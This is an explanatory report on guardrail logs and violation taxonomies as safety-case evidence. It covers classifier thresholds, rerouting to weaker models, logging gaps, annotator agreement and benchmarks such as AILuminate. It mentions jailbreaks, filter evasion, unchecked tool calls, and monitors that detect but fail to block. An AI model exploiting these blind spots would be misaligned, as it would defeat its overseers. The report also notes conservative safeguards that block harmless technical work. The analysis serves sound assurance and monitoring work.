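# Guardrail logs and misuse taxonomies as evidence that a deployed AI system is safe

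## What guardrails do and what their logs are asked to prove

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects requests, responses or tool calls while the system is in use. It can allow what it inspects, flag it for later review, change it, reroute it to another model, or block it. Companies put guardrails around large language models, the systems that generate text and code for chatbots and AI agents, because training does not reliably stop a model from helping with things its provider forbids. Guardrail decisions can be logged, and months of entries can provide counts of blocked requests, tables of the harms people sought and charts of the methods they tried.

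The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists records such as guardrail logs as evidence for claims that a deployed system is safe. How well they support such a claim depends on what the guardrail does, which of its errors appear in the logs, and what "safe" means in the claim.

### Where guardrails sit

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual arrangement. The guardrail first checks the user's input against every policy the operator has configured, such as denied topics, banned words or rules on sensitive information. If the input breaches a policy, the service sends the user a prewritten message and discards the model's run. If the input passes, the guardrail also checks the model's response. If the response breaches a policy, the service replaces it with a prewritten message or masks the sensitive part. Otherwise, the response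 reaches the application unaltered.

Guardrails most commonly check a system's input or output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also lists checks on documents the system retrieves before answering, checks that steer a conversation over several turns, and checks on tool calls, which are the instructions a model uses to operate other software. A check can be as crude as a list of banned phrases. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) also includes classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, separate language models that judge the first model's output, and monitors that inspect each action of a running program and can stop it.

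Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a guardrail may have no record of these refusals because the model itself makes the decision. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain that an attack succeeds only if the guardrail passes the prompt or the response and the model still produces harmful content. They therefore distinguish the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that get past the guardrail, from the attack success rate, which is the share that end in a harmful response from the whole system. The attack success rate can be far lower if the model refuses much of what the guardrail let through.

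A block by a safety classifier and a refusal by the model are easy to confuse in practice. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to Anthropic's customers that the two are distinct but that both arrive under the status "refusal". Another field names the category of the classifier that fired, but it can be empty. A customer who counts only statuses therefore gets a single total that combines classifier blocks and model refusals.

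A block also doesn't always mean that the user got no answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a service that retries a declined request on another model, in some categories a less capable one, and that model may well answer. A guardrail can detect a violation and still fail to stop it, so "detected" in a log means "prevented" only if the software acts on the detection. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) reproduces such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a widely available toolkit. The detector caught a planted test item, but the surrounding software dropped the finding before the step that should have acted on it. The toolkit blocked the same item after developers added the missing connection between the detector and that step.

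### Four outcomes and four rates

A guardrail that only blocks or allows items has four possible outcomes. An item counts as violating if careful reviewers applying the provider's written policy would judge it so, and as harmless otherwise. Blocking a violating item is a correct block, and blocking a harmless one is a false alarm. Allowing a harmless item is a correct pass, and allowing a violating one is a miss.

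A spam filter works the same way. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive in a month, of which 100 are spam. The filter moves 80 of the spam messages to the junk folder, along with 9 messages that the owner wanted. The month then contains 80 correct blocks, 9 false alarms, 20 misses and 891 correct passes. Four rates describe it:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all traffic that is truly violating, whether or not the filter caught it: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
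- **Recall** is the share of violating items that the filter catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly catches: 9 of 900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of caught items that are truly violating: 80 of 89, or about 90%.

The owner can work out precision by reading the 89 messages in the junk folder. Working out recall also requires finding the 20 missed messages, which are in the inbox. This hardly matters with email, because the owner reads the inbox anyway and notices the spam. But nobody reads all the traffic an AI service allows, and a person who has just obtained something forbidden has little reason to report it.

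A guardrail can enforce some policies without any misses or false alarms, such as a rule that forbids a fixed list of phrases. Amer and colleagues prove that, if the model can produce any finite string of text, an error-free guardrail is possible for decidable policies and no others. A policy is decidable when some algorithm can always determine whether a given output breaks it. Policies that depend on what a program will do when run, or on whether a statement is true, are undecidable in their idealised form. For such a policy, a guardrail can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by blocking nothing, but it cannot avoid both kinds of error.

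The theorem is about counts of strings and sets no minimum on the average error, so Amer and colleagues expressly decline to conclude that guardrails are ineffective. A guardrail for an undecidable policy might err once in a million real requests or once in three, and the only way to find out is to measure. Both misses and false alarms have to be measured, because a provider can always reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic made that trade-off for Claude Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues describe its safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Estimating these rates for a live service is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

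### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links those facts to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. Scope is hard to pin down for a guardrail because the guardrail can change. AWS, for example,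 updates the models behind its filters automatically, so the guardrail in a safety case from March may not be the one running in June.

Buhl and colleagues set two further requirements that bear directly on logs. A safety case must argue for an outcome (the system is safe enough), not just a process (the developer ran good tests). It must also start from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly otherwise, so relevant information without such an argument is not enough.

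People tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. An example in *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, shows how this can happen. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its developers trained it on adversarial examples, and the evidence is proof that they did so. That proof establishes only that the training took place. Someone still has to argue that the training made the system robust enough.

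Feakins and colleagues find a more obvious version of this fault in published work on AI safety cases. One framework offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", the engineers' term for safety cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion.

Researchers have paid little attention to operational evidence in safety arguments. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments. They recognise logs as a type of evidence, under operational and field data, but found that no more than 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring of a system in use and to decisions based on that monitoring. Someone who wants to argue from a guardrail log to a claim about safety therefore has little settled practice to copy.

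### The Turing Institute's proposition

The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Guardrails* is an entry in a public catalogue of assurance techniques, which is part of a wider platform for building assurance cases. The institute developed the platform with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. According to the institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an assurance case has a main goal claim, supported by more specific claims about properties of the system, which are supported in turn by evidence. The catalogue is meant to supply that evidence. The institute's *Technique Evaluation* defines a technique as a method that generates a "tangible evidential artefact", and one of its criteria for admitting a technique is whether the output can serve as credible evidence for specific assurance claims.

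According to the institute's entry on guardrails, they produce detailed logs of blocked content, incident reports, analyses of violation patterns and performance metrics. The institute describes this evidence as including "categorised threat taxonomies, false positive/negative rates, and temporal trends in attack patterns", and as supporting "assurance claims about deployed system safety". The following sections examine whether these records support such claims.

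The proposition is modest in one respect, since "supporting" a claim is less than proving it. But the items on the list are not all obtained the same way. Running the guardrail produces a log of blocked content, while measuring the false-negative rate (one minus recall) requires somebody to find violating items that the guardrail allowed. An operator could fill in most of the list from the log and leave the false-negative rate blank, or take it from a laboratory test on other people's prompts.

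The entry also lists five limitations of guardrails as protection: added delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds, false positives, determined adversaries who disguise their outputs, the need for constant updates, and infrastructure costs 20 to 50% higher. Evasion also weakens the logs as evidence, though the institute does not say so, because an adversary who evades the filter does not appear in the record of blocks.

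### Three claims behind one number

Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to ask anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction on one, "What, precisely, is being assured?" For a guardrail log, there are at least three possible answers, and a sentence like "our safeguards blocked 1,000 harmful requests last month" can suggest any of them.

Guardrail logs are cited as evidence for three claims. The first is that the guardrail works, which depends on its recall and false-positive rate on the service's real traffic. The second is that few people attempt misuse. Prevalence is imperfect evidence for this because it counts requests, and one person with a script can send hundreds. The third is that little harm results. That depends on what the guardrail missed, how many of those requests the model refused anyway, whether the answers gave anyone a capability they lacked before, and what blocked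 users did next, including taking the same request to another provider (displacement).

None of the three implies the others. A service with an excellent guardrail may still attract heavy misuse, and a poor guardrail may do no damage on a homework helper for eight-year-olds. If the three are confused, the number of blocks can't test whether the system is safe, because the provider can cite a high number as misuse the guardrail stopped and a low number as a sign that people seldom attempt it.

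Two invented services make the difficulty concrete. Each records exactly 1,000 correct blocks in a month.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| Correct blocks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 50 | 9,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 10% |

Service B missed 180 times as many harmful requests as Service A, but their block counts are the same. Examining the blocked requests would not reveal the difference. Suppose each guardrail also raised 250 false alarms. A reviewer who read all 1,250 blocked requests at either service would find a precision of 80%. Sorting the correct blocks by violation category would not separate the services either, since both could have the same mix of fraud, malware and weapons requests. The services differ only in the traffic their guardrails allowed, so someone has to sample and read that traffic to estimate the difference.

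Even the full table is enough to judge only the first of the three claims. Suppose Service A's model answered all 50 of the requests its guardrail missed, while Service B's model refused 8,990 of its 9,000 and answered the remaining 10. Service A's guardrail is still much better, but Service A gave 50 harmful answers and Service B gave 10. Their attack success rates, as Wang and colleagues define the term, are 4.8% and 0.1%. Whether Service B did less harm depends on what the answers contained, since ten working recipes for a nerve agent would be worse than 50 insulting poems.

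## What a guardrail records about each request

The misses that distinguished Service A from Service B were in allowed traffic, which analysts can study later only if the service recorded it. Guardrail software may only return a result to the application that called it, leaving the application to save that result in a log. NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* explains how an application can request a detailed log from NeMo Guardrails with each response, but the toolkit configures no logging by default. Months later, an analyst can examine only the fields that the software offered and the operator chose to save.

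### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that handles a million requests a month and can run commands on other machines. A user asks it to find weaknesses in a web server and show how an intruder could exploit them. The company's guardrail scores text from 0 to 1 for cyber misuse. It flags text that scores 0.5 or higher and blocks text that scores 0.7 or higher.

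| Step | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The guardrail reads the user's message | Score 0.55; flagged and allowed |
| Model | The main model decides to scan the server | Model name and time; no refusal |
| Tool call | The guardrail reads the scan command before it runs | Score 0.40; allowed |
| Output check | The guardrail reads the draft answer, which contains a working exploit | Score 0.82; blocked |
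| Final action | The application sends the request to a less capable model, which gives general advice | Name of the second model; answer delivered |

The guardrail made three decisions about this request and only the last was a block, yet the user got an answer. For this request, the number of blocks per decision is a third of the number of blocks per request. The gap can be wider in real software. In an example in NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference*, a simple greeting triggers six steps, which NeMo calls rails, and five calls to language models.

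Many systems inspect fewer steps than this. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform check user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, but the two tool checks are still in preview, apply only to agents and work only with tools that support moderation. An agent's guardrail completely overrides the guardrail of the model it runs on, so an agent can lose checks that its model had. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans the user's message and the final answer for violent content but not the tool calls, so nothing scans those calls for violence. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents, which checks the incoming message and the final response but not the actions in between. In NeMo, the output checks cover only the model's final answer, not its reasoning.

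A blank in a guardrail log can mean that the guardrail found nothing or that it did not check the text. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails helps distinguish the two by recording how many characters the guardrail inspected and how many the text contains in total.

### The fields four providers return

AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists everything that Bedrock Guardrails returns about a piece of text. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* gives a sample record from Azure's content filters. NeMo returns an entry for each rail that ran, including the prompts and replies of any language model the rail called. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a much less detailed result for the company's specialist cyber models, where a stopped request returns an error code.

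| System | Finding | Action | Threshold | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Category, with confidence from none to high | Blocked, masked or none | Strength setting of the filter | Version of the operator's guardrail |
| Microsoft, Azure filters | Category, with severity from safe to high | Filtered: true or false | Not in the sample record | Name of the main model only |
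| NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails | Result that each check returned | Whether the check stopped the request | No separate field | Name of each model called |
| OpenAI, cyber models | Error code "cyber_policy" | Request fails | None described | None described |

Bedrock's record is the most useful of these to an analyst because it lists separately what the guardrail detected, what it did, and the setting that determined its response to the detection. But the record's version number identifies only the guardrail that the operator configured. No field gives the version of the models behind the filters, so after an automatic update by AWS, two records with the same version number can come from different classifiers.

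Providers also report blocks differently. Microsoft returns an error if it blocks the prompt, but if it filters the model's answer, it gives "content_filter" as the reason the response ended. In an example on Microsoft's community site, a prompt matched the operator's own blocklist, and the error included the blocklist's name and status 400, the web's code for a bad request. Anthropic returns a refusal by Claude Fable 5 with status 200, the code for success. A dashboard that counts only failed requests would therefore include Microsoft's blocked prompts but leave out Anthropic's refusals.

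The guardrail can also fail. When a check breaks down in the newer of NeMo's two engines, the engine stops the request, just as it does for a policy violation, and a field called "failed" distinguishes the two. An analyst who ignores that field could mistake a software fault for a wave of misuse. According to *Set up guards* by Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, an application that can't reach the company's guardrail service sends the request to the model anyway, unless its developers have changed the default. An analyst could then make the opposite mistake and read an outage as a period without misuse, because neither produces any blocks.

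### Scores, thresholds and severity levels

A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold converts the score into a decision. *LLM Guard* is Traefik Labs' manual for a tool that screens traffic between applications and models. In an example from the manual, the tool blocks a prompt with a risk score above 0.7 and adds a note to the operator's records if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose the operator lowers the blocking threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. A prompt that scores 0.65 would have passed with a note last month but is blocked this month, although nothing about the users has changed. If the log contains scores, an analyst can apply the old threshold to this month's scores and compare the two months on the same basis. If it contains only the word "blocked", the analyst can't separate the effect of the new threshold from a real increase in misuse. Traefik's tool doesn't log the classifier's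 full reply unless the operator turns that on.

Some guardrails produce no score. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that the Traefik manual uses in its examples, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. Other classifiers can give different answers to the same text. The manual warns that one of NVIDIA's models does this unless the operator sets its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The record should also include the temperature, since nobody can reproduce the decision without it.

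The labels "low", "medium" and "high" mean different things in different products. In Bedrock's content filters they describe confidence, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to belong to a category, while in Azure's they describe severity, or how bad the text is. A mild insult could have high confidence and low severity, so an analyst can't add up the "high" entries from both systems. According to the cloud consultancy Classmethod, AWS's newer interface for guardrail checks uses both measures, returning a severity score for violence or jailbreaks and a confidence score for personal data such as email addresses.

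Setting names can also mislead. In a single table, Microsoft describes its "Low" setting as flagging everything of low severity and above, which would catch the most content, but also calls it the least restrictive setting. A log entry that gives the threshold as "Low" is ambiguous unless the operator has also recorded what that setting does.

### Detect-only mode

A guardrail in detect-only mode records its findings and lets the request continue. Microsoft calls this "annotate" mode and Grafana Labs calls it "warn". Bedrock would record this as a filter that detected something and took no action.

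Operators can use detect-only mode to try out a guardrail on real traffic before it blocks anyone. Uber ran its guardrail in what Pal and colleagues call shadow mode, which let the company find legitimate requests that its list of permitted uses had left out. Detect-only records also show what the model did with requests that the guardrail would have blocked, including whether it refused them. Once blocking begins, operators no longer get this information from an input guardrail, because it stops those requests before they reach the model. Microsoft doesn't offer detect-only mode for agents, whose guardrails must either block what they detect or not look for it.

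AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface, introduced in June 2026, that works only in this mode. The application sends text for checking at any point in an agent's work and receives numerical scores, and its own code determines whether to block, pass, retry or log. This gives developers more control, but the threshold and the final action exist only in that code, outside AWS's records. A developer who saves only AWS's response will have the scores but no record of what the application did with them. The operator also doesn't have to create a guardrail with an identifier, so there is no guardrail version to look up later.

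Detect-only mode doesn't necessarily record everything that passed. A Bedrock customer has to request the full output to see entries for filters that found nothing, and the full output still doesn't cover banned-word lists or custom text patterns.

### Interrupted answers

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending text to the user while the model is still writing. A guardrail that checks the output must therefore either delay the text or check it after some has gone out. Traefik's tool holds back the entire answer until it has checked it. Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter that sends the text and delivers its findings in separate messages. Each message refers to a range of character positions, so a log that omits the positions can't show which passage a finding concerns.

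Other systems stop the answer partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the company's classifiers intervene during streaming, the stream ends with the status "refusal", and one of the closing messages contains the category and an explanation. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can also appear mid-stream for some customers.

A log that marks an answer stopped partway through only as "blocked" omits how much of it the user had already received. The classifier might have stopped a recipe after the title or just before the last step. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to save the position of the passage that triggered the block, along with the text already sent or at least its length.

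### Rerouting to another model

Some providers of 2026 frontier models reroute flagged requests, though the practice differs between companies and between models from the same company. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers automatically sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. Customers could see in their API request logs which model had responded. At first, only a test version of the coding tool notified users of the rerouting.

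OpenAI used a different procedure for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, a suspicious request triggers an additional automated check, which can delay the answer. The user then receives either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but this control does not switch models without telling the user. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that safeguards for GPT-6 Astra could slow, pause or stop tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It is unclear whether OpenAI also reroutes flagged Astra requests.

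Anthropic relies more heavily on rerouting. Requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 that trigger a classifier can fall back to an Opus model, and Anthropic tells cybersecurity users to expect this often. Opus 5 and 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 for requests such as writing exploits or testing a network's defences by attacking it. API developers can set up a fallback themselves. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic returns a refusal with the name of a model to try directly. The retry arrives as a new request, and an analyst who can't link it to the first will count one person as two users, one refused and one satisfied.

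A rerouted request is weak evidence about what the user intended. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback. OpenAI's additional checks on GPT-5.6 can also run on every request from an account with a high volume of recent risky activity, whatever the new requests are about. In that case, a logged check is evidence only about the account's history. Both companies' logs would be easier to interpret if they included the text or rule that triggered the action.

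The model's name also matters because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that can decline requests to Fable 5. One would therefore expect a log to show no such refusals for Mythos 5, however its users behave.

### What the log often leaves out

Allowed content is the most important omission. A record such as Microsoft's, which marks each category of an allowed answer as "safe", is better than nothing because it gives the total number of requests checked. But it contains the classifier's opinion of the text, and somebody who wants to know if the classifier was wrong needs the text itself. (A later section looks at the misuse this can hide.)

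Refusals by the main model are hard to count when they have the same status as classifier blocks, as they do at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Streaming events* defines an event type for refusals, separate from those for failed and incomplete responses. An operator who saves these events with the guardrail's decisions can see which requests the guardrail allowed but the model refused.

Logs also tend to record little about who sent a request. OpenAI asks companies that build on its cyber models to attach a safety identifier to each of their users. If they don't, and suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend the whole organisation's access instead of one person's. Every later request from the organisation, including harmless ones, then returns the "cyber_policy" error, so an analyst who counts those errors as attempted attacks will greatly overstate the number of attacks. Even with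 identifiers, someone who opens two accounts will look like two people unless the operator has other information that connects them. Grafana Labs' software has a smaller gap. It includes blocks without a conversation identifier in its totals but not in the list that a reviewer can open, so the list can be empty on a day with many blocks.

Finally, few of these records identify the versions of the classifier, its threshold and the written policy, all of which an analyst would need because each can change separately. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 gives 6 August 2026 as the date of an update to its biology classifier, so a customer can at least check whether fallbacks rose or fell on that day. Uber continuously adjusts its guardrail's lists based on production traffic. This may well improve the guardrail, but a request it blocked in March might pass in June, and an analyst could explain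 why only with a record of the lists in force on each date.

### How long the content lasts

Providers delete the content of requests after a set period, and some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps none of it. This protects confidential business and personal information, but once the content is gone, the provider can't check whether it was right to block a request.

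OpenAI can temporarily suspend customers' access to its cyber models if their suspicious activity passes a threshold, whatever their data retention terms. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests that it classifies as potentially suspicious. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a provider that can't review content later has more reason to act at once. The same error code can therefore mean that OpenAI has suspended a user or, for zero-retention customers, that it has blocked a single request, so counts of the code aren't comparable between the two groups.

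Anthropic apparently has stricter retention rules for its most capable models. longform.social, a personal blog, reports that the company requires 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and doesn't offer zero data retention for either. The blog also reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the company uses the retained data only for safety purposes and not for training. This account is second-hand, so customers' own contracts are a more reliable source. If it is right, a reviewer who learns of a new attack method in June can't search the text of requests from March, unless Anthropic keeps flagged content for longer or the customer has its own copy. A later section covers legal duties to keep logs, which may require different retention periods.

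Operators can also remove content from their own records. Grafana Labs offers a feature that replaces matching text, such as a social security number, before storing a conversation. It tags the altered record with the rule responsible, so a reviewer can see that something is missing. But the rule applies more broadly in storage than to live requests, and the stored text may differ from what the model read.

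### A minimum record

The table below shows an invented record of the output check in the web server example. The fields can all be in one entry or spread across several entries linked by a request identifier. The operator needs to save the same fields for allowed requests, or for a random sample of them, because a log of only blocked requests isn't enough to answer most of the questions in the last column.

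| Field | Sample value | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation identifiers | r-4471, c-902 | Do three guardrail decisions concern one request or three? |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:32 UTC | Did blocks rise before or after the operator changed the guardrail? |
| User pseudonym | u-3318 | Did one person try a hundred times, or a hundred people once? |
| Step and source of the text | Output check; model's draft answer | Did the user write the offending text, or did it come from a file or the model? |
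| Characters inspected and total | 2,140 of 2,140 | Did the guardrail read the whole text? |
| Category and score | Cyber misuse, 0.82 | Would a different threshold have allowed the answer? |
| Thresholds | Flag at 0.5, block at 0.7 | Did users change their behaviour, or did the operator change a setting? |
| Classifier and policy versions | Classifier 3.2, policy 7 | Did the same classifier and rules produce the blocks in March and in June? |
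| Action and status of the check | Blocked; check ran normally | Did the text break a rule, or did the software fail? |
| Characters sent before the block | 0 | Did the user receive part of the answer? |
| Refusal by the main model | No | Would the model have declined without the guardrail? |
| Model requested and model that answered | Main model; fallback model | Did the user get an answer anyway, and from which model? |
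| Content and deletion date | Full text; delete on 13 June 2026 | Was the guardrail's decision correct? |
| Share of such requests recorded | All | How much traffic does the log leave out? |

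## How violation categories and attack taxonomies are built

The sample record at the end of the last section put a blocked answer under "cyber misuse". Somebody had to choose and define that label before the guardrail could apply it. The Alan Turing Institute's list of evidence includes threat taxonomies, but running a guardrail produces only the counts in them. People usually write the categories beforehand, and their definitions affect the counts. If a company widens its definition of fraud in June, its log will show more fraud in June even if its users behave as before.

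Logs can contain two kinds of label. A violation category names the harm or rule breach, such as fraud or hate speech, while an attack tactic names the method, such as hiding a request inside a story. If someone asks for a computer virus as part of a bedtime story, an analyst would give the request one label of each kind. A taxonomy is an organised list of these labels with their definitions.

### From a purpose to written rules

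People building a taxonomy first decide what it is for, which largely determines how finely they divide the harms. A service that has to tell blocked users what they did wrong needs a short list of plainly named categories, while a lawyer comparing several countries' rules may want hundreds.

Taxonomy builders also choose what to label, which can be a prompt, a response, a conversation, an account or a reported incident. This choice alone can change the number of violations counted. AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to judge the chatbot's response and use the prompt only as context, so reviewers record no violation if the chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, a collection of 34,248 labelled samples for training guardrails,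 uses a different unit. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report that annotators labelled each exchange as a whole, so a dangerous request followed by a refusal could count as unsafe. The researchers then had three language models judge the responses separately.

Next, the builders collect material from laws and company policies or from incident reports. Laws and policies cover harms that nobody has yet attempted on the service. Incident reports show how people actually misuse these systems, but they cover only incidents that somebody noticed. The builders sort this material into draft categories and then write rules for what each category includes and excludes. Software can also propose categories by grouping similar blocked requests, as the next section explains.

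The rules matter more than the names. These are four of AILuminate's:

| Category | Acceptable response | Unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourages smoking or extreme sports | Encourages disordered eating |
| Hate | Demeans people for their profession or politics | Demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics |
| Defamation | Makes false, damaging claims about someone who died at least 25 years ago | Makes such claims about a living person |
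| Specialized advice | Gives medical advice with a disclaimer | Gives medical advice without a disclaimer |

Readers who know only the category names will probably misread some of the counts. For example, reviewers of specialized advice check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct, so even correct advice fails without one. A chatbot can pass after giving the wrong dose of a drug if it also warns the user to see a doctor, so a low count in this category is not evidence of good medical advice.

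Some rules apply across categories. AILuminate's reviewers treat ambiguous content as benign and allow characters in a story to say things the chatbot may not. For example, a fictional bank robber can encourage his accomplice. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They developed their taxonomy for hazardous content and excluded assessing the risk of actual harm, so its categories were not meant to support an argument that a service causes little harm.

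### Labelling and agreement

Reviewers next apply the draft rules to examples. For Aegis 2.0, 12 annotators produced 86,736 annotations, and at least three people labelled each instance. If people using the same rules label the same text differently, the rules are unclear or the text is ambiguous, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn the inconsistency.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two reviewers give the same label. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 requests. Both mark the same 37 as violating and another 37 as harmless, so they agree on 74%. They disagree about the other 26, and each reviewer marks 13 of those as violating.

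Two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Each reviewer marked half the requests as violating, so by chance both would choose "violating" for 25% of them and "harmless" for another 25%. The expected agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

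For these reviewers, κ = (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

The same percentage agreement can come from much worse labelling if few requests violate the policy. In the second sample below, each reviewer marks 15 of 100 requests as violating, so the reviewers would agree on 74.5% of requests by chance (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85).

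| | Balanced sample | Mostly harmless sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say violating | 37 | 2 |
| Both say harmless | 37 | 72 |
| Reviewers disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Observed agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | −0.02 |

In the mostly harmless sample, which is more relevant to a deployed service because most traffic is usually harmless, the reviewers do no better than chance at picking out violations. Two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of requests as violating would agree about 98% of the time. Kappa has the opposite weakness, since it can be low for a rare category even when careful reviewers disagree about only a few items. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements is therefore best.

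Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues report annotator agreement of approximately 74% for Aegis 2.0. If this is a plain percentage, the corresponding kappa could be respectable or poor. Their collection deliberately mixes harmless and harmful exchanges, so the balanced sample is probably the closer comparison. However, they had more than two labels and more than two annotators, which requires a more general statistic.

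Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that their labels are accurate. The leaders of the Aegis project audited samples of the labels, sent corrections to the annotators and held group training every two weeks. Such training makes labels more consistent partly by teaching everyone the leaders' interpretation, so if that interpretation is wrong, the annotators will agree on the wrong label.

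The final step is to revise the categories. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could choose "Other" when no category fitted and describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, manipulation and fraud. Without this option, annotators would have had to put malware in an unsuitable category or label it safe.

### Categories from laws, experts and classifiers

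*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* derives its categories from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers, all of which restrict what people may do with AI. The researchers read every line, extracted each risk and merged those that differed only in wording. They did this without language models, to avoid invented entries. The resulting taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from broadest to most detailed.

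The taxonomy's 314 categories are more detailed than the documents they came from, because for privacy and discrimination the researchers combined every prohibited activity with every type of sensitive data or protected characteristic. Discrimination, for example, has 60 categories covering 20 protected characteristics, from race to pregnancy status. These combinations account for 132 of the 314 categories. They make a useful checklist for testing, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the taxonomy into a benchmark. But an operator who sorted a month of guardrail blocks into them would leave many empty.

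AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 detailed risks, such as bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). All the companies' policies prohibit harassment, but none covers more than six of these risks. Two providers' counts of harassment blocks could therefore refer to quite different behaviour.

Categories taken from rules also go out of date when the rules change. AIR 2024 notes that OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped earlier entries on depicting violence and on military uses. Its category on harm to workers comes from an October 2023 White House order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AIR 2024 is now best read as a record of the rules in force when it was compiled, and as a demonstration of how to build categories from rules.

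MLCommons relied on expert consensus to choose the 12 hazards in AILuminate. Anyone could join its working group, which consisted mostly of researchers and engineers. The group divided the hazards into physical hazards, such as violent crimes; non-physical hazards, such as defamation; and contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some settings. Users of the standard can leave out the two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialized advice. A children's app and an adult fiction service can therefore both follow AILuminate but count different content as violations.

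MLCommons still uses the 12 hazards. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) describes an update that added French, and MLCommons has since kept the same taxonomy for a draft benchmark on jailbreaks. Other developers adopt the list because it allows comparison, which is the reason *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives for using it in a new guardrail model. But the list was built by consensus, so it is a minimum that people in many countries could accept. MLCommons also restricts the benchmark to single exchanges, so it excludes hazards, such as bias, that require a longer context or repeated interactions.

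Classifiers need different categories again. Llama Guard 4 is the 2025 version of Meta's safety classifier. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes it as following the MLCommons taxonomy, with an extra category for abuse of a code interpreter, which lets a model run programs. MLCommons did not need that category because it tests chatbots' text. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the previous version used an earlier MLCommons list of 13 hazards. That list had a separate category for elections, which AILuminate now includes in specialized advice.

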